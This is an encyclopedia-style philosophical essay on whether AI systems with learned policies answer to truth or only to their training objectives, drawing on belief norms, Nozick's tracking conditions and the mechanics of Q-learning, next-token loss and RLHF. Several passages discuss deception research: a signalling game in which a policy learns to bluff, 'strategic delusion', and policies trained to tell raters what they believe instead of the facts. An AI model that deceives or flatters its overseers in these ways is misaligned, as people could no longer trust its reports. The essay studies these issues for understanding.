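# Whether AI systems that act from learned policies answer to truth or only to their training objectives

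## Learned policies, beliefs and norms of truth

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems act from a learned policy, which is a mapping from what the system has observed to its next action, or to probabilities over possible next actions. Programs that play video games, robots that navigate buildings and the language models behind chatbots can all work this way. Engineers set up a training process to produce the policy instead of writing it by hand. The process adjusts the system's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the outputs do well on some measure. No one has to enter a list of things for the system to take as true.

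Many philosophers hold that beliefs answer to truth, so a false belief is faulty however useful it is to the person who holds it. Whether something similar applies to a system with a learned policy is disputed. The system may answer only to its training objective, in which case a falsehood that scores well is not a fault. Alternatively, training in a world of facts may be able to make the system subject to the same standard as a person with beliefs.

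### A robot at a junction

A hypothetical delivery robot in an office building, here called the policy robot, takes a camera image and a destination as input and outputs a movement. At one junction, it can take a short route through a door on the left or a longer corridor on the right. After thousands of practice runs, it turns left when the image has a bright strip at its left edge, which appears when the door is open. The robot contains only parameters that turn images into movements.

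A different machine, the file robot, makes the same turn using a file of statements, one of which is "the left door is open". A planning program uses the file to work out a path. The file is an explicit belief state, a separate, readable component that stores what the system takes to be the case. An engineer can read the entry and correct it, and the system can use the same entry for other purposes, such as planning the way back or telling a visitor which way is clear. If someone shuts the door, the entry becomes false, and an engineer can find the line that is wrong. When the policy robot drives into the shut door, the only visible error is a bad turn, which is neither true nor false. Some pattern of activity in its network may serve the same function as the entry, but finding that out takes investigation.

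A language model also has a policy, which takes the text so far as its observation and outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Because tokens form sentences, which are true or false, a language model seems much more like a believer than the policy robot does, though this resemblance may be misleading.

### What shapes a policy

The training signal is the number that drives changes to the parameters. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares the two kinds of training that matter most here. In supervised learning, the signal comes with the right answer. AlexNet, an image classifier, assigns probabilities to 1,000 categories for each picture. The training program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the parameters to make that label more probable. In reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward, a number that grades what it did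 without showing what it should have done. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, received the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score. Unlike AlexNet's outputs, DQN's also affected its later inputs, so a move that earned nothing at the time could still matter because of the situations it led to.

For the policy robot, the signal might be a point for each delivery, with a small deduction for each second on the way. The training objective is the quantity that engineers set training up to improve, which here is the total of those points over a run. Neither includes anything about doors, and neither is quite what the people in the building want, which is for parcels to reach the right desk. If the sensor that awards the points cannot distinguish between desks, the robot earns just as many points for delivering to the wrong one.

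Language models often get both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next token of existing text, where the right answer is the token that actually comes next. Many then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model toward outputs that earlier human ratings suggest people will prefer.

Engineers often freeze a system's parameters before it is used, and from then on the robot gets no reward. So the claim that a deployed system answers to its training objective must be about its history. The robot turns left because left turns were rewarded during training. Butlin thinks this history is enough to make a frozen system an agent, since its outputs still come from a process that was sensitive to their consequences.

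The distinction between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning also bears on what a system might contain. Model-based methods learn which situations follow from which actions and use this to look ahead. One of Butlin's examples, an algorithm called R-Max, keeps a table of expected next situations and a table of expected rewards, then works out which sequence of actions should bring the most reward over a fixed number of steps. Model-free methods have no table of next situations. They only adjust the actions, or estimates of how much reward tends to follow each action. If the policy robot has to press a wall button before the left door will open, pressing brings no immediate reward, but it leads to a situation with a high estimated value. A model-free method such as Q-learning adds some of that value to its estimate for pressing. After enough runs the robot presses reliably, though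 no step of the method required a record that buttons open doors.

"Model-free" describes the training method, and the trained network may contain more than the method requires. Proof and experiment must settle whether it can come to contain a world model (information from which one can predict how the environment will behave). Finding one would not by itself show that the system answers to truth. R-Max, for example, has a world model by design and uses it to collect reward.

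### Why a false belief is a faulty belief

The slogan that belief aims at truth comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, Williams used it in 1973 to mean that truth and falsehood are ways of assessing beliefs, that to believe something is to believe it true, and that "I believe it is raining" is normally a guarded way of claiming that it is raining. Later writers wanted a single feature that would set belief apart from other states of mind. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts belief with imagination. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it has, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen. The false belief violates a truth norm, by which a state or statement is defective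 if it is false, however useful it may be.

J. David Velleman's account of belief begins with its similarity to pretending. A child playing elephant moves her arms like a trunk toward a chair that stands in for a pail of water, behaving as though the pail were there. Velleman calls regarding something as true in this broad way "acceptance", and he defines belief as acceptance with the further aim of accepting only what is true. Sometimes that aim is a person's intention. More often, according to *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a seminar handout on the argument, it belongs to some system within the person that natural selection, education or training has fitted to pursue it. Velleman was writing about people, but if training can instil this aim in them, it might also be able to do so in machines.

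According to the handout, Velleman also denies that belief aims at practical success instead of truth, because that aim would not explain why a false belief that happens to lead to success is still incorrect. This makes it harder to credit the policy robot with beliefs merely because it does well. Reward measures success, so a state whose only standard was reward would lack the standard of truth, which Velleman thinks a state must have to be a belief.

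Nishi Shah came to think that an aim at truth was not enough to explain how truth governs belief. *How Truth Governs Belief* (Shah 2003) and *Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman 2005) start from the observation that asking whether to believe what a president has just asserted leads immediately to asking whether it is true, while asking whether to assume it for the sake of argument does not. The way evidence controls belief cannot explain this difference, because wishful thinking influences belief too, and any control tight enough to explain why people deliberating about what to believe consider only truth would rule out wishful beliefs as beliefs. Shah and Velleman conclude that a standard of truth is part of the concept of belief, so that to think of a state as a belief is already to count it correct if and only if it is true. Critics object, according to the Internet Encyclopedia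 of Philosophy, that norms do not generally move people so directly. If the argument works, anyone who calls a robot's internal state a belief must also count that state incorrect if it is false.

Ralph Wedgwood drops the idea of an aim, remarking that beliefs are not "little archers". He takes the slogan that belief aims at truth to express only a rule of correctness, which helps to make a state a belief roughly as the rules of chess make pushing a piece of wood a move. Whiting, in *Truth*, states the rule as a permission: one may believe something if and only if it is true. This forbids false beliefs without requiring anyone to believe every truth. Similarly, a map of the London Underground is bad if it puts Waterloo on the Victoria line, but not if it leaves out Chicago.

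Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that belief has a special norm of truth. He holds that truth matters only when something else makes it matter, such as a doctor's duty to patients. If a man with an untreatable cancer skips the test and goes on believing cheerfully that he is healthy, Papineau sees nothing wrong with the false belief, provided it makes no practical difference to anybody. Calling a chess move the best one implies no "ought" unless winning is worth something, and on his view the same is true of calling a belief incorrect. If Papineau is right, the office robot's accuracy matters because people are waiting for their parcels, and the robot needs no norm of its own.

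Philosophers often bring in a related idea, direction of fit, which should be kept apart from the truth norm. It goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the list and the basket don't match, the detective has to change the list, while the shopper has to change the basket. On the usual account, beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject direction of fit as a way of defining the two. Even if the account holds, many philosophers think that assumptions and imaginings have the same direction of fit as beliefs, and a false assumption can still serve its purpose.

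The policy robot is hard to place on this scheme. Its network activity at the junction correlates with the door being open and leads directly to a turn, so a single state seems to serve as both lists. The philosopher Ruth Millikan named such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after a two-headed animal in a children's book. Her example was the honeybee's dance, which both shows where the nectar is and sends other bees to it. If the robot's state is of this kind, its descriptive side can be wrong even though the state is not a belief.

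### Three ways of answering to truth

"Answerable to truth" can mean three quite different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The least demanding condition is that someone can score a system's outputs as true or false. A chatbot's sentences meet this condition, but so do the sentences in a dictionary, so meeting it establishes very little about the source. As Hofweber and colleagues note, people can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though snow has no knowledge of wildlife. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. Developers can reward answers they know to be true, but they cannot make the training objective depend directly on beliefs they have no access to. Rewarding truth therefore may not produce honesty.

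In a stronger sense, a system answers to truth if part of the function of its internal states is to be accurate. Butlin defends the general idea that a history of selection or learning can give a thing standards of success. A heart has such standards and can malfunction, whereas a glacier pushes rocks about but has none. These standards need not concern accuracy, however, and the heart's do not. The remaining question is whether training gives the policy robot's states the function of matching the door or only that of earning points.

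In the most demanding sense, a system answers to truth if others can hold the system itself to account for error. A clinical thermometer is meant to be accurate, but a nurse who gets a false reading complains to the manufacturer and does not reproach the thermometer. Papineau observes that every human society, by contrast, has a practice of assessing whether other people's beliefs are justified. According to Whiting, a person is a fit target for this assessment because the person, and not a state inside the person, treats facts as reasons. For example, someone who believes that Smith killed Jones gives up that belief on learning that Smith was away on holiday.

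Whichever meaning is used, failing to meet a standard is different from not being subject to it. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, with a toaster, which is arational because norms of rationality do not apply to it and so it cannot break them. The same distinction holds for truth norms. Those who think a norm is involved in belief hold that a state is a belief because the norm applies to it, and many beliefs violate the norm. An error rate therefore cannot settle whether a system is subject to a truth norm. A chatbot that gets half its answers wrong might still be subject to one, while tree rings are subject to none even though they record a tree's age very accurately.

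### The two answers

The case for "only to the training objective" is that whatever is inside the policy robot is there because it helped to earn reward. If a false picture of the building had earned more reward, training would have kept it, and nothing would be wrong with that picture by the only standard the robot's history supplies. Hofweber and colleagues set out a parallel argument that pre-training makes a language model's internal states answerable to the text rather than the world, though they think further training for truthfulness can change that. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) goes further, arguing that current language models do not internally represent propositions, the things that are true or false, so truth cannot constrain what they generate in the way that factual talk requires.

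One argument that learned policies answer to truth as well as to their training objectives is that reward depends on how things are. A robot that turned left whether the door was open or closed would keep hitting it and losing points, so training favoured these parameters because they made the turn depend on the door. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction rather than truth, yet few people infer that humans have no beliefs. The missing file need not matter either, if a system's beliefs show in how it acts. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* restates a test from Ward and colleagues, under which a system believes something if it acts as though it observes that the thing is true, and would act differently if it observed that it was false.

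According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), that test is attractive because it takes no stand on whether a machine has a mind. It only requires changing the input and watching whether the behaviour changes. The test also excludes the child playing elephant, who can see that there is no pail and goes on drinking. The policy robot passes if it stops turning left once the bright strip disappears. For language models, there is also evidence from their internal activity. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) found directions in this activity that correlate with truth, and pushing the activity along them reliably changed what the models did. These states were only moderately coherent, but they fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief.

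The two sides can agree about everything the robot does at the door. They disagree about whether the state is at fault, or only the reward, when a robot earns more reward with an inaccurate state than it would with an accurate one.

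## How responding to truth differs from responding to a training signal

On an ordinary day the policy robot's turns fit both the state of the door and whatever earned points in training, so watching it work cannot show which it follows. To find out, one has to ask what the robot would do in situations where the turn that fits the door differs from the turn that earned points, and many of those situations may never happen. Philosophers who study knowledge have long asked the same sort of question about people.

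### What would have happened otherwise

A person can hold a true belief by luck. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a text abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, looked for the connection between belief and fact that is missing in such cases. He proposed two conditions, where p is any true statement that the person believes:

- If p were not true, the person would not believe p.
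- If p were true, the person would believe p.

Later philosophers call these sensitivity and adherence. When both hold, Nozick says that the belief "tracks" the truth. Adherence requires that the person believe p not only in the actual situation but also in nearby ones where p is still true and other things are slightly different. In an example Nozick borrows from Gilbert Harman, someone kills a dictator, the newspapers print the story, and then every paper falsely denies it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. Her belief is sensitive, because the papers would have had no story to print if the dictator had lived, but it is not adherent, because she would have believed the denials if she had seen them.

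The conditions apply to any policy if we replace "believe" with "output". An output is truth-responsive if it would have changed in the right direction had the relevant fact been different. The robot's left turn is truth-responsive if shutting the door would remove the bright strip from the image and make the robot turn right. An output is signal-responsive if it follows whatever earned reward or low loss in training, even when that doesn't match the facts. If someone leans a lamp against the shut door and the robot drives into the door, the robot is following the bright strip, which was associated with points in training.

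The same robot can fit either description, depending on its surroundings, because Nozick's conditions concern only the situations closest to the actual one. He discusses a driver who correctly identifies a barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies. The driver doesn't know that it is a barn, since a copy would have fooled him, but in a region without copies he might well know. If the cleaners start leaving a lamp by the door whenever they shut it, the robot's left turns stop being sensitive to the door, although nothing inside the robot has changed.

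It also matters what we hold fixed when we imagine the fact being different. Baumann's *Is Knowledge Safe?* describes Nozick's case of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her that he was fine, so she would still believe it. Yet she can surely see that he is well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the usual repair, which is to ask what she would believe by the same method, in this case looking at him. For a policy, the natural equivalent is to keep the parameters fixed and change only the fact.

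The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes Timothy Williamson's objection to requiring sensitivity for knowledge. Smith looks at Jones, who is six foot ten, and judges that he is at least six feet tall. Smith might well have judged the same if Jones had been half an inch under six feet, so the belief is insensitive, but it seems obvious that Smith knows. Some philosophers prefer a condition called safety, which says that a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. But safety is too easy to pass as a test of what an output depends on. A robot that always displayed "the roof is on" would be right in every situation close to the actual one, even with no sensor pointing at the roof. It would fail a sensitivity test, because it would display the same message if the roof were off. Williamson's case still shows that testers need to change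 a fact by enough for the system to detect it.

### Acting as though one had observed it

Ward and colleagues' test for belief also uses a counterfactual, but one about what the system observes. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the test to a small war game. One player, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It observes its own type and either defends or retreats. The other player, the target, sees this move but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller scores 2 points for not being attacked, and 1 more for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

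A weak signaller gets 1 point if it retreats, because the target attacks, and 2 points if it bluffs by defending, because the target leaves it alone. So the signaller's best policy is always to defend, and the target's is to attack only after a retreat. When a weak signaller defends, the target holds back, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. By the test, the target therefore has a false belief that the signaller is strong.

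Even when the signaller is strong, the target's belief that it is strong fails Nozick's sensitivity condition, because a weak signaller would have made the same move and the target would have believed the same thing. A system can therefore pass the belief test without tracking the truth. A test for belief has to count beliefs that are false or true only by luck. Once the test has identified what a system is acting on, we can ask whether that depends on the fact.

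According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, behaviour cannot reveal an agent's belief about something if the agent would act the same whether it was true or false. For example, a signaller that observes its own type but defends either way behaves just like one that never observed its type.

### Training time and running time

Both tests examine a trained policy, which usually runs without a training signal. The policy can follow only cues in its input, and training made it follow these particular cues because they were correlated with reward. This is true even of a game-playing policy that can see the score on the screen, once its parameters are frozen. The score is then part of its input and no longer changes the policy.

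Several cues may have predicted reward equally well during training. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) recounts the example of a network that learns to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels. Most of the training pictures show cows on grass or camels on beaches, with a few the other way round. The network learns to label green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel", and it memorises the exceptions. It makes no errors on the training pictures but mislabels every new picture of a cow on a beach. A network that had learned the shape of a cow would also have made no training errors, so the training signal could not distinguish between the two. Lopez-Paz makes the same point about a network that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may fail on four digits, because nothing in its training objective constrains what it does there.

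Because training is separate from use, a fact can affect a model's output either through the training data or through information the model receives during use. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) calls these relations derivative and live answerability, respectively. If the capital of France had been Lyon for centuries, people would have written different books, and a language model trained on those books would give a different answer. The model's answer is derivatively answerable because it depends on other people's contact with the facts. But if France moved its capital tomorrow, a frozen model with no outside information would still answer "Paris". Its answer lacks live answerability because the new fact cannot affect it.

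Reynolds considers the statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. A laboratory may produce it from a calibrated test, with logs and reference standards that can expose an error. A text-only model may produce the same words because numbers like that are common in such reports. The statement has the same truth conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory's figure would have been different if the sample had contained a different amount of lead.

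Tools can give a model a live route for correcting its errors. A language model that writes a function, runs it and sees a test fail can revise the code, while a model that writes the function in one go cannot, even if its first attempt happens to work. Reynolds reserves the term "corrective control" for systems that can detect and repair a fresh error, and he attributes it to the whole arrangement of model, tools and checkers. Such routes are specific to a task. The policy robot's camera can help it correct errors about the door, but would not help if two departments swapped desks overnight.

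### A hundred answers

Suppose a company trains a system to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each about whether a computer program matches its description. Human raters read each program without running it and approve the answers they agree with. They are right about 90 programs and wrong about 10. One possible policy always gives the correct answer, and another always gives the answer the raters believe is correct.

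| Policy | Approvals | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the fact | 90 | 100 |
| Outputs what the raters think | 100 | 90 |

The policy that outputs the facts and the policy that matches the raters agree on 90 questions and give opposite answers to the other 10. A mixed policy would gain a true answer and lose an approval each time it output the fact on a disputed question. If approvals are the training signal, training favours the policy that matches the raters, even if the raters want only the truth.

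Whether a policy learns to report the truth or to repeat its raters' mistakes depends largely on what kind of mistakes they make. If the raters err at random, nothing in a program predicts whether they will misjudge it, so a policy can't learn to match their errors, and its best way to win approval is to report the truth. If they always miss the same type of bug, a policy can learn the pattern. A noisy signal can therefore do less damage than a consistently biased one with the same number of errors.

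According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Christiano and colleagues drew a similar contrast in 2021 for systems that may contain more information than their judges have. They distinguished a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, from a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

The two policies give the same answers on the 90 shared questions, but an experiment can tell them apart even there by changing the facts and the raters' opinion separately. Suppose a program works and the raters believe it works, so both policies output "yes". If an engineer adds a bug too subtle for the raters to notice, the fact-stating policy switches to "no" and the rater-matching policy stays at "yes". The engineer then removes the bug and adds a code comment falsely saying that a serious bug remains. If the raters trust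 the comment, they change their minds, and the rater-matching policy switches to "no" while the fact-stating policy answers "yes".

Real systems would give messier results. A system that still answers "yes" after the engineer adds the bug may be unable to find it, as many honest programmers would be. Switching answers after the false comment is more suspicious, but a system that responds to truth might reasonably treat a comment as evidence. The clearest sign that a system follows the raters would be that it had run the program, found that it worked and still answered "no". Testers cannot change many facts, such as the date of a battle, so they have to look for groups of similar questions in which truth and popular opinion vary separately.

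### What corrects each learning rule

Whether training favours the fact or the raters' opinion depends on where its corrections come from. Every learning rule changes parameters in response to some number, but only some rules also contain a quantity with an accuracy condition, meaning that it can be right or wrong about something.

| Learning rule | What corrects it | What can be accurate | About what |
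|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Reward after the action | Nothing in the rule | – |
| Q-learning | Reward plus the system's own next estimate | Estimated value of an action | Future reward |
| Transition model | The next observation | Predicted next situation | The world, as far as the sensors show it |
| Next-token prediction | The next token in a text | Token probabilities | Text |
| RLHF: reward model | People's choices between answers | Predicted choice | Raters' preferences |
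| RLHF: language model | The reward model's score | Nothing in the rule | – |
| Proper scoring of checked facts | The result of the check | Stated probability | The world, as far as the check is right |

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE. After an action a in a situation s, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability with which the policy chooses the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. G is the total reward from that point to the end of the run, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose the robot turns left with probability 0.6, and left turns lead to 10 points and right turns to 7. Both totals are positive, so whichever way the robot turns, it becomes more likely to turn that way again. On average, though, it shifts toward turning left. If a single parameter sets the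 preference for left, its average change is α × 0.6 × 0.4 × (10 − 7), or 0.72α. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski compares this to giving a chief executive a fixed share of the quarter's profits without knowing whether they deserve a bonus. Any one payment may be a mistake, but the mistakes should cancel out in the long run.

Nothing in this rule is an estimate. G is the number of points the robot received, and 0.6 is its tendency to turn left, not 60% confidence that the door is open. The update can make the robot much better at its job even though none of the numbers in it could be false.

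Q-learning does contain an estimate. Q(s, a) stands for the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and the rule corrects it by the temporal-difference error, which Butlin writes as

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. In Butlin's example, a system in situation s1 can take action a2 to reach s2, then take a4 to reach s4, where it gets a high reward. We can see how credit travels backwards if we assume that the reward is 10, γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each update moves an estimate by half of its error.

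On the first run, a2 earns nothing and leads to a situation with an estimate of zero, so its own estimate stays at zero. The error for a4 is then 10, and its estimate rises to 5. On the second run, a2 leads to a situation where the best action now has an estimate of 5, so the error for a2 is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for a4 rises to 7.5. After the third run, the estimate for a2 is 4.5. If another action, a3, earns 3 points immediately and nothing afterwards, a2 now has a higher estimate than a3, even though a2 has never earned a point directly.

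An estimate of 4.5 is also wrong, since with these numbers the true value of a2 is 9. Butlin points out that the system never receives this true value. It gets only the immediate reward, and the rest of the correction comes from another of its own estimates. The estimate can be wrong only about reward, so if an office robot's sensor cannot tell desks apart, its estimate for delivering to the wrong desk can be perfectly accurate.

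A transition model, which is the part of a model-based system that predicts what follows an action, has a different kind of error. A common version is

error = −log P(s′ | s, a)

where s′ is the situation that actually came next. If the robot's model gives a probability of 0.8 that pressing the wall button will open the door, the error is 0.22 when the door opens and 1.61 when it stays shut. Reward does not appear in the formula. If the sensor began to award points for waiting in front of shut doors, the robot's policy would change, but its predictions about the button would have no reason to.

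This gives the model's predictions a standard outside the reward, though an imperfect one. The corrections come through the camera, so a good enough picture of an open door has the same effect as a real one. They also come only from places the robot visits, so once it stops using the right-hand corridor, nothing corrects the model's predictions about that corridor.

Next-token loss has nearly the same form:

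loss = −log P(next token | text so far)

A language model's training loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next in a document. In Lopez-Paz's examples, a model that gave that token a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) mentions that the language model GPT-3 would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Suppose that 70 out of 100 passages about broken mirrors go on to predict bad luck and 30 say that nothing will happen, and treat each continuation as a single token. A model would get the lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving bad luck a probability of 0.7. A probability of 0.01 would be much nearer the truth about mirrors, but the average loss would be 3.23.

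So a probability can accurately predict what people write about mirrors and still be badly wrong about mirrors. Lopez-Paz argues more generally that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, because improbable things happen every day and a lie becomes probable if enough people repeat it. The preceding text can make a true continuation more likely, since an encyclopedia continues differently from a horoscope. Evans and colleagues report that prompting GPT-3 to answer accurately went a significant way toward making it truthful. But the model was still trained to match what documents of that kind tend to contain.

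RLHF brings in people's preferences. Developers take pairs of answers from a language model and ask people to pick the better one in each pair. They then train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the picks. If r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A, the usual formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r(A) − r(B)

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made more probable. In the next stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method changes the language model so as to increase

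average score − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved, and β sets how much weight that distance gets. Developers include this term because a model whose probabilities move too far may produce strange text that happens to score well.

The reward model can be accurate or inaccurate about preferences. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that scores the wrong answer higher is accurate. The language model then learns from that score much as the robot learns from points. For a fact to affect this stage of training, the raters have to notice it and the reward model has to learn from their reaction. Reynolds therefore predicts that human preference feedback will improve a model's conversational manner before it makes the model more answerable to facts. Evans and colleagues suggest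 rewarding answers that people judge to be true, which is closer to the goal, but training would still rely on the verdicts of the ten mistaken raters. Experiments are needed to determine how much RLHF increases or reduces truthfulness in practice.

Developers can also score a system's statements against facts that someone has checked. For this they need a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty that is lowest, on average, for a system that states the probability its evidence supports. One example is the Brier score,

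(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the statement turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7. Stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. In general, if the evidence supports q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q.

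Some other plausible penalties reward overconfidence. If the penalty were simply the gap between p and x, stating 0.7 would incur an average penalty of 0.42, while claiming certainty would incur only 0.30. Marking answers right or wrong, with no credit for admitting doubt, has a similar effect. Lopez-Paz cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and evaluation which reward confident guesses are a root cause of hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements fluently.

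The logarithmic penalty in next-token loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a proper scoring rule alone does not make a probability answer to the facts. Whether it does depends on the source of x. For the mirror sentence, documents supply "bad luck" 70 times in 100, while checking what happens to people who break mirrors would supply it far less often. If fallible raters supply x and their errors are predictable, the policy scores best by stating the probability that the raters will say yes, as in the problem of the hundred answers. Even when x comes from checks, the checks cover only some statements. How the policy handles the rest depends on which cue it learned to follow, as in the cow example.

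### Keeping accuracy separate from reward

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski asks whether any capable learner needs a separate process for accuracy that reward cannot influence. He starts from a difference between predicting and acting. Someone who makes a prediction later learns the right answer and can move toward it, so Demski says prediction gets its gradients (the directions in which to change) "for free". Someone who acts learns what followed, but not what the alternatives would have brought, and may not know which of many earlier actions deserves the credit.

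Demski conjectures that learning to act must therefore be guided by learning to predict. Actor-critic methods work this way. One component, the critic, learns to forecast future reward, and another, the actor, shifts toward actions after which the forecast goes up. The forecasts are useful only as long as the critic is trained to make them accurate. If training also changed the critic to make the actor's results look good, the critic would end up forecasting high reward for everything, and the actor would learn nothing from it.

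In the 1970s John Holland developed classifier systems, in which small pieces of a program passed reward back to the pieces that had activated them. Some pieces became parasites, collecting reward by activating useful pieces while contributing nothing themselves. Demski concludes that we seem to be stuck with an "incorruptible" epistemic system, which deals with what is true, and a goal-seeking system that depends on it.

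Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that, roughly, the human brain's world model learns from errors in predicting sensory input, and its critic learns from errors in predicting reward. Neither changes in order to get more reward. This would explain why people are only occasionally prone to wishful thinking, and why Byrnes doesn't keep opening his wallet expecting to find a wad of cash. Evans and colleagues describe how reward could instead distort an AI system's beliefs. If developers require the system to say only what it believes, and then reward it for saying something false, it has an incentive to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion".

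Demski was unhappy with his conclusion because a system with limited computing power has to concentrate on predicting what matters to its goals, which makes a perfect barrier between goals and beliefs impractical. He also found it odd that a single agent should contain one part pursuing reward and another pursuing accuracy. Byrnes saw less of a problem, since he thinks of his own epistemic system as something like a pocket calculator, a tool that need not share its owner's goals. He suggested allowing goals some influence over it while making outright corruption difficult. Another participant objected that a predictor does not pursue accuracy, but only follows a procedure that tends to increase it. Demski agreed that he had overdramatised, but maintained that the rest of the agent must not be free to tamper with the procedure.

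It is less clear that the separate process is necessary. Demski himself noted that evolution produces policies directly through reproductive success, without forecasts. A reader pointed out that REINFORCE learns without a critic, though more slowly. Demski answered that REINFORCE relies on dividing experience into episodes, such as single games, and crediting each reward to the actions in its episode. The reader proposed a version without episodes that would credit every earlier action, with less credit for older ones. Demski came to regard this as a plausible counterexample, though he suspected it might still need a world in which the same situations recur. Participants also mentioned a theory of the brain in which prediction and movement use the same machinery, and a mathematical theory of learning in which the rule for updating beliefs depends on what the agent values.

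If these counterexamples hold, a system can learn to act well without any part dedicated to accuracy. Engineers might still want such a part, because its errors would count as errors even when they increased reward. Language models trained with ordinary RLHF have no such separate part. The reward changes the same parameters that earlier learned to predict text, and the distance term in the formula only keeps the model close to those earlier predictions, which were scored by how well they matched documents.

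## Philosophical arguments from training history

A frozen policy is no longer corrected, but earlier corrections produced its parameters. Several philosophers think this history determines what a network's internal states are supposed to do, and therefore whether a false state is faulty. They disagree about how much a history of text prediction, human ratings or reward can determine. The most sceptical argument concludes that a language model trained only to predict text has no beliefs.

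### A false picture that predicts the text

Hofweber and colleagues aim this argument at purely pre-trained models, which have learned to predict text and have had no other training. They grant that such a model may contain representations of the world. A representation need not be a belief, since imagining represents things too, so the issue is what would make one of the model's representations defective. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

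1. A state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective.
2. A state inside a trained model is defective only if it does badly at helping the model do what the model is supposed to do.
3. A purely pre-trained model is supposed to give each possible next token the probability that the training text supports, and nothing more.
4. A false state can help with that as much as a true one, or even more.
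5. So no state in such a model is defective merely because it is false, and none of them is a belief.

Step 4 holds even if the model has a world model, because the text may be easiest to learn with a simple but false picture of the world. Sailors who navigate by the stars get the right position by calculating as if the stars were fixed to a sphere turning around a motionless Earth. A model trained only on navigation manuals might predict them best with the same picture, and correcting its astronomy would use parameters without improving its predictions.

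Hofweber and colleagues make a similar argument about consistency. They argue that people learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so if someone's beliefs contradict each other, at least one must be false. Internet text is full of contradictions, so a model that learned it faithfully would have no reason to be consistent.

Papineau would reject step 1, since he denies that belief has a norm of truth. For those who accept step 1, the argument depends mostly on the claim in step 2 that every part of a model should be judged by what it adds to the model's overall performance.

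### Ratings, chosen texts and cameras

Hofweber and colleagues limit their conclusion to some language models. They think truth can become a standard for a model's states through fine-tuning (further training after pre-training) that rewards truthfulness, through text that developers chose because it was true, or through perception.

Fine-tuning is the most important exception because it covers ordinary chatbots. Raters in RLHF can favour answers for being true as well as for being concise or elegant, and there is then a new reason for states that help the model give true answers to persist. Fine-tuning may leave unchanged most of what a model picked up in pre-training, about volcanoes for example, but those states could still acquire a new function, as old parts do in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes accounts on which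 recent selection determines a trait's function. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that selection favoured for flight, but flight is not their function now. Selection can also preserve a trait by removing harmful variants. Fine-tuning may do something similar when it alters the states behind false answers and leaves alone the states behind true ones.

Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise a more serious doubt. The reward depends on what the rater believes to be true, so training may have made agreement with raters, rather than truth, the standard for the model's states.

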